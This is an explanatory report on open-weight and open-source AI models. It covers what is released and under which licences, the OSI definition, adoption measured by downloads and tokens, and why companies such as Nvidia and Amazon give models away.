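# Open-source and open-weight AI: who builds it, who pays for it, and how it compares with closed corporate development

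## What is released when a company calls a model open?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can therefore run the model on their own computers and change it without going through its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through its own service or a partner's. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. The frontier developers are the companies whose closed models lead general capability rankings, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Analysts often express the gap between their models and open-weight ones as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

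Companies tend to call any downloadable model "open source". The phrase comes from software, where its settled meaning is that anyone may read the code, change it and pass it on. A language model consists mostly of numbers produced by training, not code written by programmers, and a company can publish all of those numbers while keeping private how it produced them. Some developers also publish the training code, together with the training data or enough detail about the data to rebuild an equivalent. Those models are fully open, unlike most of the well-known "open" models of 2026.

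### From text to weights

A developer first collects text, such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Software removes duplicates and low-quality text, then splits the rest into tokens, which are often parts of words. Developers also use tokens to measure a model's input and output and to set its price. In pretraining, the model processes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the weights contain a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and skill that nobody entered by hand.

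The result, a base model, only continues text. Further training on smaller, more selective datasets teaches it to answer questions, work through problems and refuse harmful requests. Some of that data may come from another model. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The weights stay fixed once training stops, and using them to produce text is called inference. An inference provider runs models on its own hardware and charges for their output.

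Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, has published the whole process for one family of small base models. *Introducing Olmicro*, its announcement of 30 November 2026, covers five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (a model's parameters are, for most purposes, its weights). Ai2 pretrained them on 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on model size. It then trained each model on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and on another 100 billion so that it could handle texts of up to about 64,000 tokens. Pretraining took about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips for the smallest model, and about a week on sixteen such machines for the largest.

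Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is about a thousand times larger. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are used for any one token. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its parameters include separate blocks called "experts", and it sends each token through only 16 of its 896 experts. Each token therefore needs a small fraction of the arithmetic that the total size suggests, but all the experts must still be stored because the next token may need different ones.

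### What the weights allow

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, writes in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that anyone with a copy of a model can run it locally and pay only for hardware and electricity, or choose a third party to host it. A customer of a closed model depends on one provider's infrastructure and fees.

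How useful this is depends on the size of the model. The K3 download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). No ordinary office computer can hold that in memory, so most people have to pay an inference provider to run K3 for them. The largest Olmicro model, by contrast, fits on a laptop.

Weights also allow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. A law firm could fine-tune a model on its own contracts without sending them to anyone. Any model made by further training, compressing or merging someone else's released weights is called a derivative. Compression mostly means storing each weight with fewer bits. At the common 16 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes, but the download averages about four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot had done much of the compression before release. For other models,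 outsiders do the compression. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, who compress and adapt larger developers' models for everyone else.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some run outside the model, such as a filter that checks messages on the developer's servers, and these are not included when someone downloads the weights. Others are trained into the weights, and a person who can fine-tune the weights can try to train them out. Whether that makes a release dangerous depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible.

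A researcher with the weights can also watch the model's internal calculations and alter them. But from the weights alone nobody can tell which documents the developer collected, which it threw out or in what order it trained the model on the rest. The OSI cites a study of Olmo, Ai2's main family of language models, as an example of research that needs more than the weights. Researchers inserted new information into the training data and tracked how the model memorised and then forgot it. They needed the full dataset and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. For the same reason, someone who has only a model's weights cannot rebuild it from scratch or make a version trained without a certain source.

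### Licences, from closed to fully open

A licence sets out what people may do with the weights they have downloaded. The common permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, come from software and let anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also has terms on patents and requires users to mark the files they have changed. Other developers write their own licences, which typically put conditions on large users but not on small ones. In either case the model is open-weight. The usual range is therefore closed models, open weights with a restrictive licence, open weights with a permissive licence, and fully open models.

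A single line from closed to open doesn't show when a developer offers a generous licence but keeps the data secret. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* presents a framework that began with a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts. It treats openness as a gradient and assesses data, code, weights and documentation separately, deliberately naming no correct level. This is useful for choosing between two models, but less useful for applying a law or funding rule that depends on whether a model qualifies as open source. The OSI wrote a definition with a threshold for that purpose.

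### The Open Source AI Definition

The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It is separate from the Open Source Definition for software, whose ten points cover the terms for using and redistributing a program. The second point requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. When the OSI began work on AI, nobody could say clearly what that form was for a trained model.

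The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires the developer of an open-source AI system to release three things. The first is information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list the data available publicly or from third parties and say where to get them, even if there is a fee. The second is the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under an OSI-approved licence. The third is the model's parameters, on approved terms. These requirements support four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it.

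A developer cannot avoid the requirements by releasing only "open source weights", because the definition requires the same data information and code for weights on their own. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed when volunteers tested the definition on existing models. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mixtral carries the Apache 2.0 licence, so it failed because of missing components, not its terms of use. The OSI treats these results as a learning exercise and does not certify models.

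Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports that the part about data drew criticism even before the final version. The critics want the definition to require the data themselves. They argue that someone with only a description cannot reproduce the model exactly or look up the document behind a false or biased answer, and has to trust that the description is accurate.

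The OSI replies that training data are not the equivalent of source code. People who modify a trained model do not always go back to the data, and the volunteer groups that examined real systems rated the code for training and data processing as more important for modifying a model. The OSI also argues that many countries let developers train on material they may not redistribute, and that privacy law protects medical records. An article on All Things Open adds that requiring developers to publish their data could push them into breaking copyright law, or leave open source models with permanently smaller datasets than their closed rivals. The OSI therefore sorts data into four classes. It requires developers to share open data, say where to find public data and data for sale, and describe in detail any data they cannot share. A hospital, for example, could then use the description to assemble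 a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

The reply is convincing about modification, because the hospital can build its own version. It is weaker about study, another of the four freedoms. Studying the hospital's version would not reveal why the original model gave a particular answer, and an experiment like the one on Olmo is impossible without the actual text. The OSI concedes that data matter for studying a model, but it accepts the loss because it thinks the alternative would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

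### Three releases compared

Ai2's Olmo models are at the open end of the range. The Olmo 3 models of late 2025, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, come with training data, code, checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that the dataset, Dolma 3, contains six trillion tokens, and VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* gives the licence as Apache 2.0. Ai2 also released the data and code for the newer Olmicro, along with 1,707 checkpoints.

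The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, offers *GLM-5.3-Flash* on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which does not require anyone to publish data or training code. Moonshot AI's K3 has its own licence, printed in full on the *Kimi-K3* page. That licence lists weights, configuration files, code and documentation among the things it covers, but not training data.

| Who wants to do what | Olmo 3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi K3 |
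|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs it for its own staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small firm fine-tunes it and sells an app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An app has more than 100 million monthly users | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it prominently displays "Kimi K3" |
| A large cloud company sells access to the model | Yes | Yes | Only after a separate agreement with Moonshot AI |
| A researcher retrains it without one data source | Yes, given the computing power | Not from the weights alone | Not from the weights alone |

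The clause about cloud companies applies to any firm that sells access to language models if the firm and its affiliates together took in more than $20 million over twelve months, counting all revenue, not just revenue from hosting models. Such a firm needs the agreement before any commercial use of K3. The licence exempts internal use and access through Moonshot's certified partners, and a product with the model built into a specific feature does not count as selling access. The July 2025 licence for K3's predecessor, K2, was looser. Willison points out that it added only the duty to display the name.

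*免费的代价* ("The Price of Free"), an article in the Chinese business outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), compares GLM-5.3-Flash with K3 and with MiniMax's M3, and calls GLM-5.3-Flash the only one of the three that is open source by the international standard. This is correct for the licence, but the AI definition also requires data information and code, which an MIT licence does not provide. M3 also has a $20 million threshold, but it applies to the yearly revenue of the product concerned. Commercial users below it must still display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify the company once.

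Terms can also differ between models from the same developer. Z.ai's larger *GLM-5.3* has its own licence instead of the MIT licence. The technology site ITHome (IT之家) reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass through a security review before offering the model to others as a service. Chinese developers have begun to add such conditions largely because the income from a free model goes to whoever runs the servers.

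### Disclosure is falling

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Confusingly, Mozilla prints the ten points of the software definition beside this result, although the demand for data information comes from the AI definition. The OSI's critics demand more disclosure of training data than the OSI does, so these sixteen models fail both standards. The audit covers only prominent releases, and Ai2's work shows that fully open models still appear, at smaller sizes.

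Longpre and colleagues had measured the same thing by downloads. They obtained the complete download history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and paid trained annotators to record the details of 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Models with disclosed and available training data drew 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. 2025 was also the first year in which models without such disclosure drew more downloads than models that meet the OSI's definition.

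The fall may reflect a change in which models people download, rather than greater secrecy among the same developers. Before late 2022, the typical download was a small model for classifying or searching text, with 217 million parameters on average, and researchers commonly built these on well-known datasets. People then moved to much larger models that generate text and images, whose makers face greater commercial and legal risks if they disclose their training data. Either way, the effect is the same for someone who downloads a model. The figures stop in August 2025, before the large Chinese releases of 2026, but Mozilla's audit a year later gives no reason to think that disclosure has recovered.

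## Who makes, adapts and uses open models?

A released model usually passes through several organisations before anyone uses it. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, trains the Qwen family of models and uploads the weights to Hugging Face and to ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs. Other people compress the files or fine-tune the model for a particular language or task, then upload their own versions. Someone with a good laptop can download one of these and run it at home, while a company without suitable hardware can pay an inference provider to run it.

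### Who does what

Developers of base models do the pretraining, which is the expensive part. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks the prominent ones. It lists nine American organisations, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, IBM and Ai2, and thirteen Chinese ones, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. For Europe it lists only Mistral AI, a Paris company, and Hugging Face, which trains some small models of its own.

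Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, with their documentation and licences. Uploaders can record which model a derivative came from, and researchers use these records to trace fine-tuned models back to Qwen or Meta's Llama. Developers can also require users to accept conditions or give their details before downloading a model's files, as Meta does with many of its Llama models.

Intermediaries make large models usable on ordinary hardware. Longpre and colleagues found that the average model people downloaded in 2025 had about 20 billion parameters, while the median had 406 million. A minority with powerful machines raise the average, and most other people need a small or compressed model. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. They serve users of LM Studio, which runs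 language models on a personal computer, ComfyUI, which generates images, and MLX, Apple's software for its own chips. The largest group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek, the highest-placed developer of base models, at 9.6%. These groups train no base models, but they influence which new releases a laptop owner can run and how much quality those models lose in compression.

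Other contributors change what a model does. Many publish LoRA adapters, which are small files of extra weights that users load on top of an unchanged base model. Training an adapter takes much less computing power than fine-tuning every weight, so hobbyists can afford it.

Running a model requires a program that loads its weights and carries out the arithmetic. Two free, open-source programs that do this are llama.cpp, for personal computers, and vLLM, for servers. vLLM groups requests from many users so that the same chips can process them together, which lowers the cost of each request. Inference providers rely on software of this kind and add the hardware, electricity and technical support.

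A developer who doesn't want a contract with each provider can use OpenRouter, which offers one account for many models and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. In *State of AI*, a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reported that the service had over five million developers as users and connected them to more than 300 models from over 60 providers.

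Many developers use both open and closed models. In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to be used in a finished product or service. When asked about obstacles, 27% of respondents named the cost of hardware, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla concludes that the problem is a lack of tools rather than capability. Mozilla campaigns for open source and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the survey answers support it.

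### Five years of downloads

The download history that Longpre and colleagues used for their figures on data disclosure also shows who made the models. It covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The researchers excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads.

Old models were a bigger problem because automated software tests keep downloading them for years after people have stopped using them. vLLM's tests, for instance, routinely download OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022. For most of their analysis, the researchers therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

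They divide the history into three periods. In the first, before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads, and the United States as a whole for over 60%. Google's BERT was typical of the small search and classification models of the time.

The second period began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights came out in August 2022. Image generators of its type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% within a year. Hobbyists produced thousands of adapters for particular artistic styles, and developers outside the top twenty increased their share from 20% to more than 50%. In this period, an individual user called Bingsu released adetailer, which finds faces and hands in generated images so that other software can redraw them. It is tied with a version of BERT as the most downloaded model in the dataset.

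The third period runs from late 2024. Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14%. Two groups not assigned to any country had larger shares: individuals with no listed affiliation had 33.8%, and online groups with no single home country had 23.8%. The share of downloads held by companies of all nationalities fell from 69% in 2022 and earlier to 37% in 2025, while the share held by universities and non-profits stayed roughly level.

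### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is a standard economic measure of how far a few participants dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of all participants' shares. If four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of downloads, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the largest grows to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, it rises to 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. A monopoly scores 1, and a hundred developers with 1% each score 0.01. (Regulators usually square percentages, so their scale ends at 10,000.) Because squaring gives most of the weight to the largest shares, thousands of hobbyists with tiny shares add almost nothing to the index, and they lower it only by taking downloads from larger developers.

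Longpre and colleagues calculated the index separately for developers and for countries. They give values of around 0.3 and 0.6 for 2021 but don't make clear which is which. The 0.6 is almost certainly the figure for countries. The index can never exceed the largest single share, so a value of 0.6 for developers would require one company to have at least 60% of downloads, when the top three companies together had 40% to 60% at the time.

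Both measures fell as Stable Diffusion brought in new developers, most steeply in early 2024. They started to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen were gaining downloads quickly. The researchers suggest a cycle in which a new technology lets newcomers in, then the market consolidates around the next leaders. This is plausible, but the five years of data include at most one such cycle, and the rise had lasted only a few months when the data ended.

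### Language models on their own

Lambert and Brand study a narrower group of about 1,500 prominent text-generating models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and models like BERT. Their work grew out of the ATOM Project, a campaign for more American investment in open models. A finding that America has fallen behind helps that campaign, although anyone can check the recent download counts.

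| Region | Cumulative downloads, March 2025 | Cumulative downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China passed the United States in model downloads in late July 2025. Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese total, with 942 million downloads by March 2026 against 476 million for Llama. Alibaba releases Qwen models in many sizes, and the small ones are the most popular. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Qwen has a significant lead in every size class except models above 250 billion parameters, where DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads.

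Derivatives give a better idea of which models other developers build on. Lambert and Brand count fine-tuned models and adapters with more than five downloads, excluding copies only converted to run on personal computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The 69% may be a temporary peak, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Since May 2025, Qwen's share has more typically been 40% or somewhat above. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%. The European share, which depended on Mistral's early models, fell from 58% to 4% in two years.

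### Adjusting for size

Raw totals favour small models, which are cheap to run and which automated tests load constantly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely collects 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Lambert and Brand therefore propose a Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares each model with others of similar size and age:

RAM = the model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ the tenth-highest total in its size class *t* days after release

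Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had about 2.4 million downloads in its first 30 days. The tenth most downloaded model in its class at 30 days had 500,000, and dividing the first number by the second gives Qwen3.5-4B a score of 4.8. Lambert and Brand use tenth place instead of the average because one very popular model can raise the average of a class about tenfold.

Two American models do exceptionally well on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B still scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 19.4 after 14 days and 11 after 60 days. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 throughout.

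This is weaker evidence of American models' relative popularity than Lambert and Brand suggest. Both American models are in the class between 100 and 250 billion parameters, where competition is weak. GPT-OSS 120B has 37.8 million lifetime downloads, while the runner-up, an old Mistral model, has 6.1 million. Z.ai's GLM-5 also scored 20.2 at 30 days, in the largest class. The metric does show that an American company can still find a large audience when it releases a strong model at a size that few others offer.

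### Why the Chinese shares differ

In Lambert and Brand's regional totals, China accounts for 56% of downloads, more than three times the 17.1% in the study by Longpre and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of model each study counts. Lambert and Brand count only text generators, which made up just a fifth of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' annotated sample for 2025. Longpre and colleagues also include image, speech and search models, and many of the most popular of these are American or European.

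China's share also depends on who gets credit for derivatives. For the 17.1% figure, Longpre and colleagues credit each download to whoever uploaded the file, so a download of a compressed DeepSeek model from lmstudio-community counts towards an international online group, not China. Such groups and unaffiliated individuals account for 57.6% of downloads in the study. Of the downloads attributed to a named country, China's share is about 40%. In some other analyses, Longpre and colleagues credit the developer of the original model instead. Lambert and Brand avoid the question by counting only the releases on their list.

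The studies also handle repeat downloads differently. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download of a model per user per day. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, after removing abnormal spikes from the older data. If a testing system fetches the same model fifty times in a day, the first study counts one download and the second counts fifty. Small models receive most of these repeat downloads, and Qwen's lead is greatest among small models, so 942 million probably overstates its lead.

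The two studies also cover different periods. Longpre's data stop in August 2025, when Lambert and Brand put China only 23 million downloads ahead of the United States. Both studies therefore show China narrowly ahead by the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Lambert and Brand put the lead at 428 million.

Neither study can measure use. A cloud company may download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy, while a student may download ten models and open none of them. Both datasets also omit downloads from ModelScope. Lambert and Brand argue that these errors don't affect the main trends, because other evidence on usage shows the same trends. That is true for countries, but not for individual developers. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model was processing 27.2% of the open-model tokens in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, with no comparable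 rise in downloads.

### What people run

OpenRouter counts the tokens that pass through its service, which is closer to actual use. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* give totals for the ten busiest models over the thirty days to 7 December 2026. Adding them up by developer produces this table:

| Developer | Country | Trillion tokens | Share of the top-ten total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (two models) | China | 387.7 | 61% |
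| Z.ai (two models) | China | 67.7 | 11% |
| Tencent | China | 56.6 | 9% |
| OpenAI | US | 32.9 | 5% |
| Anthropic | US | 32.2 | 5% |
| Moonshot AI | China | 18.5 | 3% |
| MiniMax | China | 18.3 | 3% |
| Nvidia | US | 17.2 | 3% |

Chinese developers have 87% of these tokens. Qwen, which dominates the download counts, doesn't appear in the top ten at all.

The share of all traffic is lower, because a top-ten list leaves out the many less popular models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives a total of 210 trillion tokens for the week to 22 November. Six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of them, and three American ones processed 19 trillion. Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of the week's traffic and American ones at least 9%. The other 38% went to models outside the top nine, so the top-nine figures are not national totals,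 although they are often quoted that way. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine, and the whole platform processed 7.18 trillion tokens a week.

A model's country of origin does not determine whether it is open. Nvidia, an American company, has an open-weight model in the table. Mozilla checked the ten models with the most tokens in August 2026 and found that eight were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, put open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models.

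Positions change quickly. Meta had 37.4% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none by August, according to Lambert and Brand. Xiaomi was still third in early October 2026 (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*) but is missing from the December table. Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65% of its traffic in the latest week. Developers can switch models on OpenRouter by changing a line of code, so a high share there doesn't imply much loyalty.

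OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. Its figures exclude use through developers' own services, cloud platforms and consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own machines. In late 2025, when OpenRouter was handling just over a trillion tokens a day, OpenAI's own service for developers averaged 8.6 trillion, according to a16z. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter data because they thought its selection of models and users was too limited and its numbers were skewed towards models that developers can't easily reach elsewhere.

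Gateways that other companies run for different customers also show a rapid rise. On the gateway of Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, open-weight models went from 11% of tokens in April 2026 to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports 56% for August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports more than 70% for October. At Databricks, a data company with a more corporate clientele, the open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% by November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). That comparison covers only models that Databricks hosts itself. The share clearly depends on the customers, and nobody has a figure for the whole market.

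Open models account for a much smaller share of spending than of tokens because they cost less per token. On Vercel's gateway in August, they accounted for 56% of tokens but 14% of estimated spending. On OpenRouter, where writing software is the largest category by spending, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending in that category, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

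### Which models scientists use

Scientists have a particular reason to prefer open weights, because they can keep a copy of the exact model and rerun an experiment years later. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examines whether scientists act on this reason.

Dunivin searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Many of these names have other meanings (Gemini, Falcon and Llama, for example), so a trained classifier checked ambiguous matches. Another classifier separated authors who used a model in their research from those who only mentioned one, and its output matched the reference labels 89% of the time. A third removed statements about using ChatGPT to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

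About 60% of these papers used models from more than one family, usually to compare them. Among such papers from 2026, 87.2% included an open-weight family, as expected in comparisons. Papers that used only one family are better evidence of preference. The share of these using an open-weight family reached 44.0% in the first half of 2026, while the share using OpenAI's closed GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%. Qwen rose to 22.0%, half of the open-weight share, while Llama fell from 12.0% to 8.6% in a year and Mistral had 0.8%.

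The change is strongest in China. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For open-weight models from other countries, such as Llama and Mistral, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%, so a stronger preference for openness alone doesn't explain the difference. Dunivin concludes that scientists are choosing particular model families, possibly because of price, quality, language or institutional support, rather than choosing models because they are open.

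The comparison between countries leaves out many papers because Dunivin could find the authors' country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, compared with 82% of papers from all years that used a closed model. The remaining papers therefore understate open-weight use, and nobody knows how the missing Qwen users divide between China and elsewhere. Dunivin also classifies papers by model family, not by how the authors accessed the model. A researcher who used Qwen through Alibaba's paid service counts as an open-weight user, whether or not anyone kept a copy of the weights.

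## Why do American and European companies give models away?

A company that publishes a model's weights has paid for all of the training, but any inference provider can download the model and sell its output. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Others benefit without paying, which gives the company less reason to train such models.

Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to recover the cost of training. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer spends $100 million training a model that anyone can run for 50 cents per million tokens. If the developer keeps the weights private and charges $3 per million tokens, it earns $2.50 per million and recovers the training cost after selling 40 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, another provider can charge 60 cents and still make a profit. The developer then has to match that price, so it earns 10 cents per million and must sell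 1,000 trillion tokens to break even.

Companies can host a model with an MIT or Apache licence without paying its developer, and some hosts are big enough for this to matter. Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

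Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue, and complained that the value wasn't reaching the people who made them. Some of that gap reflects low prices and would remain even if developers did all the hosting themselves. A company that gives away a model that was expensive to build usually needs to make its money from something else.

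### Selling chips

Two products are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with cars and petrol. A company that sells one of them gains when the other is free. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI models run on, so an inference provider that hosts Nvidia's free Nemotron models probably buys or rents Nvidia's chips.

Open models also give Nvidia a wider range of customers. Frontier developers buy enormous numbers of chips, but they have alternatives to Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, and OpenAI has agreed to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Amazon. If thousands of companies run their own models, Nvidia depends less on a few large buyers.

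Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes a more public-spirited case. It compares open weights to open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that tightly controlled their code and now supports most of the internet. This argument is compatible with the commercial one, but only the commercial one explains why a chip company in particular would pay for the training. A weakness of the strategy is that open models also run on other companies' chips, but Nvidia can tolerate this as long as most people who download a model run it on Nvidia hardware.

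### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon sells two complements to AI models. Its cloud division, AWS, rents out computers, and Amazon designs chips for them. AWS grew 28% in the first quarter of 2026, and the chip business passed $20 billion in annualised revenue (Amazon (2026)).

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, the first open-weight model it had developed itself. Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. It is meant for programming and for agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) notes that the model handles only text. Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026) reports that Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock, the AWS service for running models.

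The licence lets people run, change, fine-tune and redistribute Ergo without a fee, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. But according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), a company that wants to offer Ergo as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 has the same threshold. The clause directly addresses the free-rider problem, and is one reason Ergo's licence doesn't count as open source.

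Amazon also has an advantage in speed. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second on Bedrock, which runs it on Amazon's Trainium3 chips. A "Turbo" mode, so far open only to a limited group, adds a second Amazon chip and reaches 2,200. Amazon provides software for running Ergo elsewhere, but TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), reports that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips and that it is unclear how easy it will be to run on other setups at first. A customer can therefore choose Ergo knowing it could leave AWS, then stay because the model runs fastest there.

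Amazon gives different reasons. Amazon (2026) says customers want control of their AI, whether by running a model on their own hardware or by adapting it with their own data. Millward reports that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on models and chips, said customers had asked for a competitive open model from an American provider because they worried about security, regulation and continuity of supply. DeSantis also conceded that Ergo is not quite as good as the latest closed models.

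Customers probably did ask for this. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) in July that customers were shifting towards cheaper open models. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. But income from hosting and chips, rather than customer demand, explains why Amazon would pay to train a free model. Amazon can collect that income whichever model customers choose, and it is also investing $50 billion in OpenAI, whose models it sells on Bedrock. Ergo gives AWS something to offer customers who would otherwise run a Chinese open model with a cheaper provider.

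### Weakening a rival

A free model can also hurt a competitor that charges for its own. If the two are similar enough, customers will switch unless the competitor lowers its price. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that open models will turn AI models into interchangeable commodities, which would be disastrous for frontier developers' profit margins.

Meta was the obvious candidate for this strategy because it makes its money from advertising and had little income from models to lose, while OpenAI depended on selling them. There is little sign that the strategy worked. Meta's Llama models were popular, but rivals earned more by selling access to their own (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Anthropic's annualised revenue has since passed $65 billion. The later pressure on prices came mainly from China. TechCentral.ie reports that cheap, advanced Chinese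 open models led American companies to cut prices and build cheaper models of their own. A free model can't hurt rivals much unless customers can use it in place of paid ones, and for most of Llama's history customers with difficult tasks had good reason to keep paying.

The strategy is awkward for Amazon. If Ergo forces OpenAI to cut its prices, it reduces the value of Amazon's own investment.

### Outside help, standards and recruits

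When a popular model comes out, other people write software to run it, fix problems and adapt it to new hardware. The developer can use most of this work for free. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, people could run it with vLLM, llama.cpp and several other programs, most of which outsiders maintain. Meta had done something similar with its Open Compute Project, which published its designs for servers and data centres. Manufacturers standardised on the designs, and Meta says this saved it billions of dollars.

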